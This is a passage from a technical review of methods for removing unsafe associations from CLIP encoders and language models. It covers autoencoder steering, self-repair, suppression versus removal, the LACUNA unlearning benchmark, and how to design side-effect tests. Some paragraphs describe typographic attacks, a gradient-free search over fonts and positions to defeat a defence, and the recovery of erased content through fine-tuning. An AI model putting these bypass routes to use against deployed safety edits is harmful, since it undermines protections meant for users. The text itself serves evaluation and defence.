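One reply to the worry about superposition is that neurons and heads are the wrong units. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of added network that He and colleagues used to remove nudity, provides different units called features. Each feature is a direction that should have a narrower meaning than a neuron does.

In *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) changed individual units in CLIP's image encoder and measured how precisely each change altered the model's output. By their measures, about 10 to 15% of both neurons and autoencoder features can be steered, but the autoencoder has so many more features that it offers thousands more steerable units. Suppressing selected features improved results on Waterbirds, on a set of celebrity faces and on typographic attacks. Because the researchers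 intervened on the features directly, this is causal evidence that features are useful for steering the model. It doesn't show that a typical feature is cleaner than a typical neuron, since about the same share of each was steerable.

The work on nudity supports the same conclusion, since subtracting a single feature's direction in the text encoder succeeded where deleting MLP weights had failed. However, this approach requires training the autoencoder first, so Hufe and colleagues count it among the typographic defences that require gradient-based training.

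An autoencoder can only help separate mixed meanings. Even if it finds a feature that represents only "woman", deleting that feature removes both the stereotype about nurses and the model's ability to find photos of women. To remove only the stereotype, an edit would have to change how later parts of the model use the feature.

### Whether the rest of the model stays the same

Removing a component can break others that depend on its output. When D'Incà and colleagues edited MLP matrices in the text encoder, for instance, the encoder almost stopped finding the right captions. Other components may compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair, and restore the behaviour that the edit was meant to remove.

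A little of this compensation happens because removing a head shortens the picture's vector, even if no other component changes what it does. Suppose that one head moves the vector 2 units towards "pizza", other heads move it 1 more unit the same way, and everything else moves it 4 units towards "apple", at right angles to "pizza". The vector is (3, 4) with length 5, so its cosine similarity with "pizza" is 3/5, or 0.60. Without the head, the vector is (1, 4). Its similarity would be 0.20 if its length were still 5, but its length is 4.12, so the similarity is 0.24, which restores about a tenth of the loss.

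In the stronger form of self-repair, later heads or neurons supply more of the missing signal. This is harder to predict than plain redundancy because an engineer can find a redundant head by examining the intact model, but a head that takes over only after an ablation looks harmless until then.

The best evidence for self-repair in image-text encoders comes from neurons in ViT-B/32. Gandelsman and colleagues found a gap between the results of removing the neurons' second-order effects and those of ablating the neurons themselves, though self-repair may not explain all of it.

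It is unclear whether later layers compensate when attention heads that carry an unsafe association are removed, an effect called self-repair. Yasser and colleagues change only the heads' terms in the final sum, so the change never reaches the later layers. Hufe and colleagues switch heads off while the model runs, so their gains already include any self-repair, but they don't measure it separately. Madasu and colleagues found that larger models lose less accuracy when consistent heads are off and suggest redundancy as a reason, but self-repair would produce the same result.

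Researchers could easily test this directly by subtracting the chosen heads' contributions from the final sum, then switching off the same heads in a full run and comparing the two results. If the written word's effect recovers in the full run, some later component is supplying it.

### The main removals side by side

The table compares the main removals. The first four rows cover ViT-L/14 image encoders, or both encoders in the case of D'Incà and colleagues, and the last two cover Stable Diffusion.

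| Removal | Share changed | Gain on target | Loss elsewhere | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-reading heads (Hufe and colleagues) | 29 of 384 heads (7.6%) | Accuracy on RTA-100 up 16.6 points | ImageNet-100 down 0.2 points, word recognition down 30.3 | No random heads |
| Gender heads (Yasser and colleagues) | 4 of 384 heads (1.0%) | Cramér's V from 0.381 to 0.362 | Accuracy on nurses down 5.4 points, overall up 0.4 | Random heads from the same layers, ten draws |
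| Heads with a consistency score of 5 (Madasu and colleagues) | 16 of 384 heads (4.2%) | Gender skew from 34.7 to 32.2, race skew from 59.3 to 59.8 | CIFAR-100 down 2.6 points, Country-211 down 8.7 | Random heads for accuracy, none for bias |
| Unsafe weights (D'Incà and colleagues) | At most about 2% of the edited matrices | Safe picture chosen for unsafe captions, from 5.2% to 11.7% | Mean zero-shot accuracy down 11.4 points | Gradient pruning, no random weights |
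| Nudity weights in the image generator (Chavhan and colleagues) | About 0.12% of the model | Prompts that produce nudity down 94.1% | Match to captions from 31.3 to 29.9, measured after removing a style | Weights more active for neutral prompts, in example pictures |
| Nudity direction in the text encoder (He and colleagues) | One direction | Exposed body parts detected, from 304 to 7 | Match to captions from 31.3 to 31.0 | No random direction |

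The gains are measured on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The measured losses depend heavily on what the researchers chose to test. For example, removing the text-reading heads causes almost no loss on ImageNet-100 but a large loss on the word-recognition test.

Even a small edit can reduce the model's general performance. D'Incà and colleagues changed at most about 2% of the weights in the matrices they edited, but mean zero-shot accuracy fell by 11.4 points. Only the gender study has a layer-matched random control for the behaviour it was meant to reduce, so it provides the strongest evidence that the particular components matter, although its effect is among the smallest.

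### Removal and suppression

An edited model may pass every test because its weights no longer hold the association, or because the edit blocks the usual route from the association to the output. Blocking the route only suppresses the behaviour, and another input or further training may bring it back. Removal is lasting if the behaviour returns no more easily than it would develop in a model that had never learned it.

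By this standard, several of the edits look like suppression. D'Incà and colleagues reverse the signs of weights, so anyone who knows which weights they changed can restore the original model exactly by reversing them back. Hufe and colleagues stop certain heads from writing to the CLS token but leave the word in the patches, and their edited ViT-L still picks the right word from the shorter list 35.5% of the time. Suppression may be enough for a product whose owner controls the inputs and never retrains the model, but it is less reassuring for a model that strangers can download and fine-tune.

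Erased content can come back in practice, since D'Incà and colleagues cite studies in which users recovered it from edited image generators.

One way to test for this is to train a probe on the edited encoder's vectors and see whether it can still predict the removed information. Hufe and colleagues report their word probe's accuracy only for the intact models. Measuring it on the edited models would show how much information about the word still reaches the CLS token.

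Probe results need careful interpretation, however. The same team trained a linear classifier to tell pictures with printed labels from the originals. It separated them perfectly but classified many originals that contained real writing as free of text, so it had evidently learned what the printed labels look like. Likewise, a probe that fails after an edit may have missed information that is still present in a different form. Probes also suit concepts better than associations, because a probe should still be able to tell women from men in an encoder that no longer links women to nursing.

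If researchers used the word "naked" to choose which components to remove, they should also test the removal with "without clothes", misspellings, other languages, and pictures in place of text. For typographic attacks, they should test new fonts, sizes, positions and handwriting. An attacker could also try a thousand combinations of font, colour and position and keep the one that works best. Hufe and colleagues consider it infeasible to test their defence against attacks designed to get around it, because text in a picture isn't differentiable and can't be optimised by gradients, but this kind of search doesn't need gradients.

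The hardest test of whether the removal lasts is ordinary fine-tuning on new data. A hospital might download an encoder with its text-reading heads turned off and train it further on scans with printed markings. If those markings help predict the diagnosis, other heads could learn to read them. None of the four encoder studies in the table reports such a test, so the best evidence comes from language models.

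### LACUNA: erasing facts whose location is known

It is hard to check whether an edit has erased something if nobody knows where the model stored it. If researchers use an attribution method to find the location, they measure only agreement with that method. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location before the model learned the facts.

They continued training two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and documents about 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group a different, randomly chosen 5% of the weights in most of the network. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. After training, the task was to make the model forget details such as email addresses for people in three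 groups and keep them for the other three.

The team measured how precisely a method targets the right weights by scoring every weight on how much the method had changed it and, in some versions, in which direction. Localisation precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from outside them. A value of 0.5 means the method changes weights indiscriminately, and 1 means the scores separate the two sets perfectly.

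Three existing methods did badly. AlphaEdit and MemFlex first select parts of the network and then edit them, while SimNPO trains the whole model to avoid the unwanted answers. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO had the highest precision of the three at 0.515, barely above chance. Yet it suppressed the answers almost as well as OracleGrad, a comparison method that applies a simple training procedure only to the forget groups' weights. OracleGrad's precision of 0.915 is expected because the team specified which weights to edit, but its results show the effect of editing the right ones.

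The team then fine-tuned every edited model on details of other invented people and asked about each of the 100 forgotten people 200 times. Models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the forgotten email addresses. Those edited with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those edited with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. So a method can do well on the usual tests while leaving the information in the weights. For email addresses, the more precise edit lasted better.

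Hase and colleagues found that edits to GPT-J worked almost equally well in layers that didn't seem to hold the fact. This may be partly because they measured the model's answers straight after the edit. An edit in the wrong place may be enough to change an answer but still leave the old fact available for later training to bring back. Hase and colleagues didn't test this, so it is still a guess.

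LACUNA has limits as a guide to encoders. It scatters each group's facts over random single weights, which is probably not how a model stores anything by itself. This puts methods that select whole modules at a disadvantage, though measuring precision only within the selected modules didn't improve their scores. The team also didn't run causal tracing on these models, and used layers that earlier work had recommended for AlphaEdit. For phone numbers and driving licences, SimNPO resisted the fine-tuning as well as OracleGrad did, so precision isn't always what makes an edit last. The main comparison also lacks a version of OracleGrad restricted to the same number of wrong weights, which would show whether it matters which weights are edited or only how many.

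An email address is a single fact, while an unsafe association in CLIP is a tendency learned from many captions. I expect such a tendency to be more spread out and harder to erase, but nobody has built the equivalent test for an image-text encoder. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that even facts may not have a precise location in ordinary models. They suggest confining sensitive material to chosen weights during training, so that developers know where to delete it later. That could work for an encoder too, but only for one trained this way from the start.

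### What a sufficient test for side effects would contain

Most of the studies report average accuracy on a few standard datasets, which can hide many changed answers. Suppose an edit causes the model to misclassify 100 of 5,000 pictures that it used to get right, and to correctly classify 90 that it used to get wrong. Accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, which is within sampling error, but 190 answers have changed. If the 100 new errors are mostly photos of male nurses or shop signs, the edit has a serious side effect that the average doesn't show. A test should count the answers that change in each direction and break them down by class and by group of people.

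It also needs the following parts:

- **Close neighbours of the target.** After an edit against guns, these would include drills, toy guns and the plain query "a photo of a gun". Damage tends to be worst where the encoder must make fine distinctions. The edit by D'Incà and colleagues, for example, cost far more accuracy on flower species than on broad categories.
- **Abilities that share the same parts.** TextSpan labels or autoencoder features can suggest what else the removed components do, and researchers should fix this list before they see any results.
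- **Random edits of the same size in the same layers.** These need several draws, and the researchers should measure both the target behaviour and the side effects for each draw.
- **Different strengths of the edit.** Two methods are comparable only at the same gain on the target or the same loss elsewhere, so each needs a curve instead of one chosen setting.
- **The systems that use the encoder.** A chat model reads the patch vectors and an image generator reads the vectors of all the tokens, so a test on the final embedding can miss damage to either.
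- **A second round after fine-tuning.** The researchers would train the edited and the original encoder on the same harmless data, then repeat all the tests on both. This shows whether the association has come back and whether the lost abilities have.
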